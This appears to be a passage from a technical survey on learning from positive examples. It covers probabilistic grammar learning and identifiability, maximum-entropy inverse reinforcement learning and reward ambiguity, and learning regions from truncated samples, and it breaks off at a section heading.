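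The proof starts with one way the computer could produce x, which is to receive the shortest program for μ, with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and then produce x with probability μ(x). So λ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). Encoding the data with λ therefore takes at most K(μ) more bits than encoding them with μ, however long the data are. This total is the sum of the extra bits at each position, and s_j is at most (ln 2)/2 times the average number of extra bits at position j.

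Chater and Vitányi used the same limit to bound overgeneralization. If the learner gives a total probability of Δ to next words that the grammar forbids, the words that can occur share only 1 − Δ, so encoding the next word takes at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) extra bits on average. When Δ is 10 percent, this is 0.15 bits per word. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the limit allows an error of this size for only about 6,600 words. In general, Chater and Vitányi state that the expected sum of Δ over an endless text is at most K(μ)/ln 2. Their proof gives the smaller bound K(μ) × ln 2, which is 693 when K(μ) is 1,000 bits.

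We can apply this to the number sets by replacing the programs with the candidates and using the same priors as in the example of Horning's procedure. Suppose the true set is {1, 2, 3}, which has a prior of 1/16. Then log₂ 16 = 4 bits replaces K(μ), and the expected waste on numbers above 3 totals at most 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8. With the ten draws used earlier, the probability the learner assigns to numbers above 3 falls from 8.5 percent before the first draw to 2.9 percent after the tenth.

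The learner also rarely makes the opposite mistake of greatly underestimating a word's probability. It never gives a possible continuation a probability of zero, and the expected number of words whose probability it underestimates by a factor of f or more is at most K(μ)/log₂(f/e), for any f above e ≈ 2.72. For a factor of 100 and a source with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, this bound is 192 words.

None of this contradicts Angluin's negative theorem, because the learner never settles on a language. Since λ gives every finite sequence some probability, the learner always overgeneralizes slightly. No program can compute λ exactly, but one can approximate it.

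### Good predictions with the wrong support

Let P give probability 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3. Let Q give a total probability of one millionth to the numbers above 3, halving from each number to the next, and divide the rest equally among 1, 2 and 3. P and Q assign every event probabilities that differ by at most one millionth. If P is the true distribution, a learner that predicts with Q loses only 1.4 bits over a million draws compared with one that predicts with P. But the support of Q is all of N, so if the numbers above 3 are forbidden, this learner is wrong about infinitely many numbers even though its predictions are almost perfect.

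It can take more than a million draws to detect the difference, because even if Q is the true distribution, there is a 37 percent chance that the first million contain only 1, 2 and 3.

Chater and Vitányi suggest, informally, that the learner could judge a sentence grammatical if it gives the sentence a probability above zero. But λ gives every sentence a probability above zero, so every sentence would pass. A higher threshold would reject grammatical sentences that are very rare, such as their example of a sentence with 1,000 clauses joined by "and". Their theorem limits how much probability the learner gives to ungrammatical words as it follows a text, but does not provide a test of whether a given sentence is grammatical.

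### Identifying the distribution exactly

In 2017 Vitányi and Chater extended Angluin's theorem on identifying a distribution from i.i.d. draws. As before, a learner can succeed if a program can list the algorithms that compute the candidate distributions. They proved that a learner can also succeed if a program can list all the other algorithms. The learner then works with the algorithms not yet listed. Unlike the learner that uses λ, theirs is an ordinary program.

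Many familiar models qualify, including probabilistic phrase-structure grammars with rational probabilities and all distributions that a program can compute within a fixed time limit.

1. After n draws, take the first n distributions on the list.
2. For each distribution, compare the probability of each item with the item's share of the draws. Unseen items can be left out once their total probability is below 1/√n.
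3. Keep the distributions for which the largest difference is below √(ln n / n).
4. Guess the first one that remains.

This works for largely the same reason as Angluin's test, but it compares the shares of single items. By the strong law of large numbers, each share converges to the item's true probability with probability one. The tolerance shrinks slowly enough to keep the true distribution but eventually excludes every wrong distribution listed before it.

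The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. Suppose P is the true distribution and Q comes before it on the list. They differ most on the number 4, which has a probability of half a millionth under Q and zero under P. The tolerance falls below half a millionth only after about 130 trillion draws. Comparing likelihoods would favor P by 1,000 to 1 after only about seven million.

Vitányi and Chater proved a weaker result for examples that depend on one another. They call a sequence typical for a source if it passes every computable test of randomness for that source. Equivalently, encoding the sequence with the source's probabilities never takes more than some fixed number of bits beyond the shortest possible description. If the data are typical for at least one source on the list, their learner settles on a source for which the data are typical. This may not be the source that produced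 the data, because the same data can be typical for several sources.

In their example, one source produces the letter a forever. Another does the same with probability 1/2, and otherwise produces a fixed number of a's followed by b's forever. After that number of a's, the first source is certain to produce another a, while the second is equally likely to produce a or b. An endless run of a's is typical for both sources, so a learner who sees one can't tell which source produced it or whether b could ever have occurred.

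### The claim about all computable distributions

The 2011 paper by Hsu and colleagues had announced a stronger theorem for independent examples, which required only that the distribution be computable. Vitányi and Chater tried to prove it in *Identification of Probabilities of Languages* (2012). No program can list exactly the computable distributions, so they started from a larger list that a program can produce. This list also contains functions whose probabilities add up to less than one, and they tried to separate these from the true distributions. This is difficult because a program can only approximate the functions on the list from below, so a total that has reached 0.999 may or may not rise to one.

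Laurent Bienvenu, Benoît Monin and Alexander Shen found that this approach fails. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) prove in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* that the stronger theorem is false even for a coin whose probability of heads may be any computable number. For any program that tries to identify this probability, and any chance of success above zero, there is a coin of this kind for which the program's chance of success is lower.

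The reason is easiest to see for a program that must succeed with probability one. We start with a coin and wait until the program has probably output the coin's exact probability of heads. We then change that probability by an amount too small to have affected the flips so far, which makes the program's answer wrong, and repeat. These probabilities converge to a computable number. If that number is the coin's true probability, the program is likely to give a wrong answer at every stage. Bienvenu and colleagues needed a longer argument to rule out programs with a small chance of success.

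All these coins have the same support as long as heads and tails are both possible. A learner can find out which results are possible in a few flips, but it cannot in general identify the distribution. The distribution can therefore be much harder to identify than the language.

If the probability of heads is a rational number, a program can list its possible values, so the 2017 theorem applies. Vitányi and Chater had already narrowed their claim to sets that can be listed in one of the two ways above in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013). In their 2017 paper, they made the same correction to the theorem announced in 2011.

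Bienvenu and colleagues also found a positive result they had expected to be false. One program works for every computable source, including sources of dependent examples, if success means only that, after some point, the data are typical for every source it guesses. The program may keep changing its guess forever, and there is no limit on how poorly its guesses fit the data.

### The logical problem of language acquisition

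English speakers say "Which team do you wanna beat?" but reject "Which team do you wanna win?", even though "want to" is fine in both. If a child assumes that "want to" can always become "wanna", no correct sentence will ever show the child that this is wrong. Children also seem to receive little correction and to ignore much of it. Some linguists concluded that children must be born knowing such restrictions. Others wrote of a "logical problem" of language acquisition.

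Vitányi and Chater reply that many restrictions are too arbitrary to be innate. We can say "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing", but not "I enjoy to sing". They argue that their theorem removes the logical problem, because a learner can acquire a language with such exceptions from positive examples alone. Chater (2004) had argued in *What can be learned from positive data?* that if the problem were real, it would apply to everything people learn from experience.

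The theorem refutes the claim that positive examples can never correct an overgeneral rule, as Horning's theorem had already done under different assumptions. But it assumes that the source's distribution is on the learner's list, and it does not explain how a child would get a suitable list. A list of everything a program can compute within some time limit contains no knowledge specific to language. English might be so far down such a list that no child could reach it, and innate knowledge could help by moving English nearer the top. Someone who believes in innate grammar can therefore accept the theorem.

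### How many years of English?

Anne Hsu and Chater asked the question about particular rules by comparing two grammars that differ only in whether they include a certain restriction. As in Horning's comparison of the universal grammar with Feldman's, the learner adopts the restriction once it saves more bits in encoding the sentences than it adds to the grammar.

The number of bits saved depends on how surprising it is that the forbidden form never appears. Suppose a restriction on a contraction takes 100 bits to encode. If speakers contract half the time in similar contexts that allow it, each full form in the restricted context saves one bit, so 100 occurrences are enough to justify the restriction. If they contract 90 percent of the time, about 31 are enough. If they contract only 1 percent of the time, the learner needs about 6,900.

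Hsu and Chater estimated these frequencies from a 385-million-word collection of American English, 90 percent of it written, and assumed that a child hears six million words a year. The 2013 review by Hsu and colleagues gives learning times that range from a few months to more than a lifetime. Learning the restriction on "wanna" would take 3,800 years. These times are calculated for a child whose grammar uses 100,000 different symbols, and they would be roughly half as long with only 200. Hsu and colleagues therefore trust the order of difficulty more than the number of years.

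Their 2011 experiment tested that order on 15 constructions. They recruited 200 native speakers of English online, who rated sentences from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (extremely odd). Each construction had two sets of four sentences, and each participant saw one sentence from each set. One set was:

- "Tom donated the hospital a large amount of money", which breaks the rule
- "Tom donated a large amount of money to the hospital"
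- "Tom gave the hospital a large amount of money"
- "Tom gave a large amount of money to the hospital"

Hsu and colleagues subtracted the difference between the last two ratings from the difference between the first two. This removes any general preference for one word order, leaving a measure of how strongly people object to the forbidden form. They expected stronger objections to violations of the rules that were easier to learn according to their method.

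The correlation between this measure and predicted ease of learning was 0.67 for one group of sentences and 0.63 for the other, both statistically significant. According to a rival theory, children avoid misusing a construction simply because they have often heard its correct form. The correlations with the frequency of that form were 0.43 and 0.38, and neither was significant.

With only 15 constructions, these results do not clearly separate the two theories. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.67 is about 0.24 to 0.88, which includes 0.43. The participants were also aged 15 or over, so the experiment measured what people end up knowing, not how children learn it.

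The estimate of 3,800 years to learn the rule for "wanna" is hard to reconcile with the view that children learn such rules from statistics alone. Speakers reject "Which team do you wanna win?", and even half the estimate would be 1,900 years. Either people have another source of information about the rule, or they represent it in a way that makes it much easier to learn than the estimate implies.

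### Data, computation and representation

Chater and Vitányi did not claim to have shown that children can learn language from positive examples. Their learner uses a distribution that no program can compute, and it may receive unlimited data. They point out that people who argue against this kind of learning usually also claim that no amount of positive data would be enough, so a result about unlimited data is a fair reply. The learner in the 2017 theorem is a program, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

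A finite bound on total errors may also be too weak to show that a child could learn in time, because it covers an endless text and does not limit when the errors occur. If a restriction matters only once a year, a learner could get it wrong for a thousand years and add at most 1,000 to the total.

The bound also depends on how the learner represents hypotheses, because K(μ) is the length of a program in some programming language. Switching to another general-purpose language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the source. This difference doesn't affect results about unlimited data, but it may be large compared with what a child hears. Chater and Vitányi estimate that several standard kinds of grammar differ by at most hundreds or thousands of bits, while Noam Chomsky's government and binding theory seems to need far more. In their 2013 review, Hsu and colleagues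 call the choice of representation crucial for learning in practice. A child born with a suitable representation would need less data, so the theorems are compatible with innate knowledge of this kind.

Real speech also contains mistakes, but the theorem on overgeneralization assumes that every sentence the child hears is grammatical. If adults sometimes say ungrammatical sentences, those sentences have a probability above zero, so they belong to the support of the distribution. A learner that identified this distribution perfectly would know how often people make each mistake, but it could no longer use the support to determine which sentences are mistakes.

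## From 2008: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and what it can recover

The theorems so far concern learning a language or a distribution over strings, but in inverse reinforcement learning the learner infers an expert's goals from recordings of the expert's behavior. These recordings are also positive examples, because they show only what the expert chose to do, without labeling the alternatives as wrong. Since 2008, many researchers have assigned each candidate goal a probability distribution over behavior, much as Horning assigned each grammar a distribution over strings.

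### Why optimal behavior says little about the reward

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The reward and the probabilities of moving to each new state depend on the current state and the action. A discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

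Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains a set of demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the rewards and finds a good policy. The demonstrations are recorded sequences of states and actions, called trajectories. Researchers hope the inferred reward will also predict what the expert would do in a new environment, which a copy of the expert's policy cannot do.

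Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are far too many of them. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, because no other action would do better in any state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out another trivial answer. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, we can give that action any positive reward and the others zero.

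More demonstrations don't help. Like N in Gold's example, the zero reward is compatible with everything the learner could ever see.

### The maximum-entropy model

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers, who do not always take the best route. They described each route by its features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum of those features. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that a learner who matches the expert's average features earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

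But many distributions have the same averages. Suppose a driver can take three routes, with delays of 0, 1 and 2 minutes, and takes them on 67, 24 and 9 of 100 trips. The average delay is 0.42 minutes. It would be the same if the driver took the first route on 79 trips and the third on 21, or the first on 58 and the second on 42.

Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, because it encodes no preference beyond what the averages require. The two alternatives above have entropies of 0.74 and 0.98 bits, and the maximum for this average delay is 1.19 bits.

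To find this distribution in general, let f(ζ) be the features of trajectory ζ and f̃ their averages in the demonstrations. We maximize −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. With multipliers θ and μ for the two conditions, setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0.

So ln P(ζ) is θ·f(ζ) plus a constant, and we can interpret θ as the reward weights. If R(ζ) is the total reward of a trajectory, the model is

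P(ζ) = exp(βR(ζ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βR(ζ′)) over all possible trajectories ζ′.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β determines how strongly the expert favors trajectories with high rewards. Ziebart and colleagues do not use a separate β because the weights already include it.

If the three routes have rewards of 0, −1 and −2 and β is 1, the exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which sum to Z = 1.503. The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With β = 2, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. With β = 0, the driver ignores the rewards and takes each route a third of the time.

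### How unused routes count as evidence

The learner looks for the weights that give the demonstrations the highest likelihood. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The derivative of ln Z is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z, which is the average of the features under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the observed features minus the expected ones. It is zero when the two match, so maximizing the likelihood leads to the same distribution as maximizing the entropy.

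For the driver, a weight of 0 on delay gives an expected delay of 1 minute. The observed average is 0.42 minutes, so the gradient is −0.58 and the learner lowers the weight. At a weight of −1, the expected delay is 0.425 minutes, and the gradient reaches zero at a weight of about −1.01.

The demonstrations affect only the first term of L, but Z includes every route the driver could have taken. Suppose there is a fourth route that the driver never uses. If the learner gives it a reward of −1, Z rises from 1.503 to 1.871, which lowers the probability of every route the driver did use. A driver with these rewards would have only about a one in three billion chance of avoiding the fourth route on all 100 trips. N had a lower likelihood than {1, 2, 3} for the same reason.

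The model also gives the learner a reason to reject the zero reward, which makes all routes equally likely. The 67, 24 and 9 trips are about 600 billion times as likely under rewards of 0, −1 and −2 as under the zero reward. If the learner instead assumed that the driver takes only optimal routes, it would have to conclude that all three were equally good.

If a route never appears in the data, we can't tell exactly how bad it is. If the driver had taken the first route on all 100 trips, the likelihood would keep rising as the weight on delay fell towards minus infinity. A weight of −5 gives all 100 trips together a probability of 51 percent, and −10 gives them more than 99 percent. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the driver dislikes a route or is forbidden to take it, which matters when the aim is to learn constraints.

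A road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute Z backwards. The Z of a state is a sum over its actions, where each action contributes the Z of the next state multiplied by the exponential of the reward. An action's share of this sum is its probability. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which the learner uses to calculate the expected features.

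They applied the method to GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features. In a test on 7,403 trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72 percent for the fastest route. To save time, they included only reasonably good routes in Z, so the drivers' avoidance of all other routes did not count as evidence. The test measured how well the model predicts behavior, and a model can predict behavior well even with the wrong reward.

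### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When chance partly determines the next state, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(R) by the probabilities of the transitions. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behavior. It can be badly wrong in other cases. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 2 or −2 with equal probability. The approximation weights the gamble by the average of e² and e⁻², which is 3.76, so it predicts that the agent gambles 79 percent of the time even though both options have the same expected reward.

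*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) presents a causal-entropy version that avoids this problem by counting only the uncertainty in the agent's own choices, given what has happened so far. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer call this version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

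In this version, the agent maximizes the expected discounted total of its rewards plus λ times the entropy of its policy at each step, where λ = 1/β. If r(s, a) is the reward and T(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′, three equations describe the solution:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summing over actions

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

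Q is the value of taking an action, V is the value of being in a state, and π is the policy. The agent averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, so the gamble has a weight of e⁰ = 1 and the agent takes it half the time. If each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, the two versions agree.

### Do demonstrations determine the distribution?

Identifying the distribution was enough to identify a language, because the language is the distribution's support. Under the maximum-entropy model, however, every finite reward gives every possible trajectory a positive probability, so the support is the same for all of them and the learner must rely on frequencies. We therefore need to ask whether the demonstrations determine the distribution of trajectories and whether that distribution determines the reward.

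With unlimited data, the answer to the first question is yes for a process with finitely many states and actions. Cao and colleagues explain that if every state is reachable from every other, each action occurs infinitely often in each state. The observed frequencies then converge to the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. The learner does not need a prior or a list of candidates because it has only finitely many probabilities to estimate. In Angluin's negative theorem, by contrast, the infinite languages could always contain another, rarer string.

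*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) also proves a bound for finite samples. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 22 features, each between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. About 21,700 demonstrations are then enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, a policy whose average value per step is within 0.1 of the expert's. With a discount factor of 0.9, each demonstration needs only 42 steps. The bound grows slowly with the number of features, reaching about 36,400 demonstrations for 2,200 features.

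Finding the reward of an action can take much more data if the expert rarely chooses that action. A fourth route with a reward of −10 would appear on about one trip in 33,000. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that error bounds for recovering the exact reward depend on the inverse of the lowest action probability, and that this inverse can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

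### Does the distribution determine the reward?

Even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, the policy doesn't determine the reward. Taking logarithms in the equation for π and substituting the one for Q gives

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v is the expert's value function V. The learner knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues proved that v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v, this formula gives exactly one reward, and the expert's policy is optimal for it.

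We can check this by substituting the reward from the formula into the equations above and trying v as the value function. Then Q(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s), and the second equation gives λ ln Σ π(a | s) + v(s). The probabilities sum to one, so this equals v(s), as required. Since these equations have only one solution, v is the value function and π is the optimal policy.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward has 50 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy provides only 40 independent numbers and leaves the 10 values of v undetermined.

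Changing v is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Potential shaping moves reward from one step to another without changing which actions are better. Suppose the first of the three routes has two roads that meet at a bridge, while the other routes have one road each. With no discounting, the driver's choices depend on the total reward of the two roads but not on how it is divided between them. Rewards of 0 for both roads therefore lead to the same choices as −3 for the road to the bridge and +3 for the road after it.

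Either reward predicts the driver's behavior on the same roads well enough. But suppose builders extend the first road so that it leads directly to the destination. The driver will still take it 66.5 percent of the time if its reward is 0, but only 9 percent of the time if its reward is −3.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Cao and colleagues and Joar Skalse and colleagues with showing that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in this model. They found that the learner must know the reward up to a constant if it has to predict behavior correctly after any small change in the transition probabilities and under any limits on what the agent may do. Demonstrations alone are therefore not enough if the reward can be any function of states and actions.

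Restricting the form of the reward can solve the problem. For example, if the reward of each road is a fixed weight times its length, the learner can rule out −3 and +3 for the two roads, because lengths are never negative and so the rewards cannot have opposite signs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient condition on the features for exact recovery, which a learner who knows the transition probabilities can check.

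### What the entropy assumption contributes

Because of the entropy term, the learner can infer how much worse an inferior action is from how often the expert takes it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. With λ = 1, the expert takes the better action 88 percent of the time, so the learner can infer that the difference is 2. If we replace the entropy term with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, the expert always takes the better action when the rewards differ by at least 1, so the learner cannot distinguish a difference of 2 from one of 20.

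A binding limit on behavior has a similar effect. Suppose a rule allows the expert to take the better action at most 75 percent of the time. With the entropy term, the expert stays at this limit whenever the difference in reward is greater than about 1.1. Even a learner that knows the rule can then infer only that the difference is at least about 1.1.

### A second environment, discount factor or deadline

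Cao and colleagues proved that the learner can usually recover the reward up to a constant by observing experts with the same reward in two different environments or with two different discount factors. Each policy gives its own formula for the reward, and the two must agree:

λ ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 50 linear equations in 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine at least one of the two value functions up to a constant, and therefore the reward.

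In the bridge example, we could watch the driver after the builders extend the first road, or watch a second driver with the same rewards and a discount factor of 1/2. For the second driver, rewards of −3 and +3 are worth −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 in total, so the first route has a probability of 31 percent instead of 66.5 percent. A change that affected only the third route would not help, because a driver who took one of the first route's two roads would still always take the other.

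Cao and colleagues also tested this numerically with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the learner the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and started it from six random initial guesses. The learner reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not find the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. They warn that the result can be unstable when the policies are estimated and the two environments are too similar. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same approach with two and three experts.

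A time limit can have the same effect as a second environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers experts who act for a fixed number of steps, with rewards that stay the same and actions whose outcomes are certain. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters, so the expert's choices show how the actions in each state compare. Earlier choices also depend on where the actions lead, so they provide information about how the states compare.

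This does not work in every environment. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step. Every path of a given length from a given square lands on white squares the same number of times, so adding the same amount to the reward of every white square does not change the robot's behavior. This problem disappears if the robot can also stay on its starting square. Cao and colleagues, who extended the result to random transitions, show that a deadline one step longer than the distance to the farthest square is then enough.

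### The parallel in econometrics

Economists had studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s. In 1987 John Rust modeled decisions about when to replace bus engines. In models like his, called dynamic discrete choice models, people always choose the action that is best for them, but each action also has a random payoff that the researcher cannot observe.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this model is equivalent to the causal-entropy model if the hidden payoffs are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale. When λ = 1, each sequence of states and actions has the same probability under both models, so the learner cannot tell from any amount of such data whether an expert chooses partly at random or has reasons that the learner cannot see.

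Kang reports that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already found the ambiguity in 2002. They resolved it by assuming that the researcher knows the reward of one action, called the anchor, in each state. In Rust's example, the anchor is replacing the engine. If the anchor's reward is zero and λ = 1, the learner can find the other rewards in three steps.

1. For each action, the difference between its log-probability and the anchor's gives the difference between their values, Q(s, a) − Q(s, anchor).
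2. The anchor's reward is zero, so V(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′) − ln π(anchor | s). This equation has exactly one solution for V.
3. V and the anchor's probability give Q for the anchor, and the differences from step 1 give Q for every other action. The reward is then r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Kang calls the anchor a normalization because it does not restrict which behavior the model can describe. But if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, predictions about a changed environment can be wrong too. In the bridge example, a learner who assumes that the second road's reward is 0 will conclude that the first road's reward is also 0. If the true rewards are −3 and +3, the learner will greatly overestimate how often the driver takes the extended road.

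Some researchers instead try to learn which part of the apparent reward is potential shaping, for example with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. Kang argues that this method recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

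### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many algorithms ignored the ambiguity, which became a practical problem when researchers tried to use learned rewards in new environments. Researchers have recently extended the theory and looked for ways to work with or reduce the ambiguity.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on potential shaping to continuous states and actions. In this setting, the learner also cannot determine the reward on sets of states and actions that the expert has zero probability of reaching.

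Another approach is to choose one of the compatible rewards by a fixed rule, so that the learner has a definite target. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first estimates the policy and then chooses the compatible reward by least squares. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also estimates the policy first, then recovers a normalized reward. Both papers analyze finite-sample error, but they measure it from the chosen reward, which may not be the expert's.

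In games, the learner may not need the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* aims for a reward that approximately preserves how each player responds to the others. It shows that even this weaker goal can be impossible if the learner observes only one pair of the players' policies.

If the learner can choose where the expert gives demonstrations, it can reduce the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how informative an environment is by how much a small change in the reward would alter the expert's policy there. If some change would have no effect, the learner can't detect it from any number of demonstrations in that environment. The learner first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the one that would add the most information to what it already has.

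After the first phase, the bound on the learner's worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. Performance in a new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations from the available environments cannot reduce the resulting error.

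Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 10 random environments of varying similarity. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss of expected reward over 1,000 new environments. The loss was 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn and 0.126 when it chose the most informative one from the start. In another test, with 100 mazes, a learner that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100.

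The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

Villin and colleagues assume that the learner is given β. Without it, even demonstrations in every possible environment determine only the product βR. For example, rewards of 0, −1 and −2 with β = 1 lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, −10 and −20 with β = 0.1. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a careful expert with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

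## 2015 to 2025: learning a region from samples that stop at its boundary

A learner may also want to know where an expert is not allowed to go. If some area is off limits, the expert's recorded positions stop at its edge. Statisticians have long studied a simpler version of this problem, with separate points instead of trajectories. A source produces points at random, but the learner sees only those inside an unknown region and must infer the region from them. Statisticians call such data truncated. Francis Galton analyzed an early example, the speeds of American trotting horses, in the 1890s.

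The learner's error is the probability that a new point from the original distribution, before any hiding, lies in exactly one of the guessed and true regions. Overgeneralization therefore counts as an error, even though the learner never sees a hidden point. If the original distribution can be anything, no learner can keep this error small, even for half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line. Natarajan proved this in 1987 for learners that must answer with a half-plane and never include a point outside the true one. Later researchers extended the result to learners without these restrictions.

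### The truncated density

Points on a line have a probability density p(x), and the probability of a region is the area under p over that region. If S is the true region and p(S) is its original probability, the points that remain have the density

p_S(x) = p(x) / p(S) for x in S, and 0 elsewhere.

Dividing by p(S) makes the probabilities add up to one. It also lowers the likelihood of regions that are too large, just as each number had a lower probability under {1, 2, 3, 4} than under {1, 2, 3}.

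Suppose the original density is the standard normal curve and 100 examples all lie below 1. The curve has 15.9 percent of its area above 1, so without truncation such a sample would have about a 1 in 32 million chance of occurring. The region below 1 therefore has a likelihood about 32 million times that of the whole line. The absence of points above 3 is much weaker evidence of truncation, because 100 draws from the full curve would miss that area 87 percent of the time.

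If the learner does not know the density, samples may be missing above 1 even without a boundary there. Another source's density might follow the same curve below 1 but be only a thousandth as high above 1. Even if no samples were hidden, 100 draws from this source would all fall below 1 about 98 percent of the time.

A learner may know that the curve is normal but not its mean or standard deviation. Fitting an ordinary normal curve to a large truncated sample would give a mean of −0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.79. This curve has 5.2 percent of its area above 1, so 100 draws from it would all fall below 1 about 0.5 percent of the time. The lack of samples above 1 is still evidence of a boundary, but much weaker than when the learner knows the curve.

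### Choosing the smallest region

If the learner knows p, it can consider the candidate regions that contain all the examples and choose the one with the smallest probability under p. This region also has the highest likelihood.

Suppose the chosen region R leaves out a part of S that has probability e. Since S also contains all the examples, R cannot have a higher original probability than S. The part of R outside S therefore has probability at most e, and the total error is at most 2e. We can use positive examples to estimate how much of S a guess leaves out, and the known density then limits how much the guess includes outside S.

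The candidates must not be too varied, or the smallest region would be just the examples. A common measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidates can divide in every possible way, which is 3 for half-planes. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2019) uses the standard result that, for a fixed level of confidence, a sample size proportional to VC × log(1/ε)/ε is enough to keep e below ε.

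### Substitute negative examples

A learner that knows the original density can also draw new points from it and label them all negative. Some of these points fall inside S, so their labels are wrong. In 1998 François Denis showed that a learner can still use such points to reduce the problem to learning from examples with some incorrect labels.

In the normal example, the learner might start with 1,000 real examples below 1 and add 500 substitutes. About 421 of the substitutes fall below 1 and 79 fall above it. The learner counts how many labels each guess gets wrong.

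| Guessed region | Real examples left out | Substitutes included | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 406 | 250 | 656 |
| Below 1 | 0 | 421 | 421 |
| Below 2 | 0 | 489 | 489 |
| The whole line | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The true region has the fewest errors because real examples outnumber substitutes everywhere inside it, and only substitutes lie outside it. If there were more than about 1,190 substitutes, they would outnumber the real examples even inside the region, and the empty region would have the fewest errors.

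Kontonis and colleagues note that nearly all earlier work on learning from positive examples relied on exact knowledge of the original distribution to produce such substitutes.

### Random solutions of a formula

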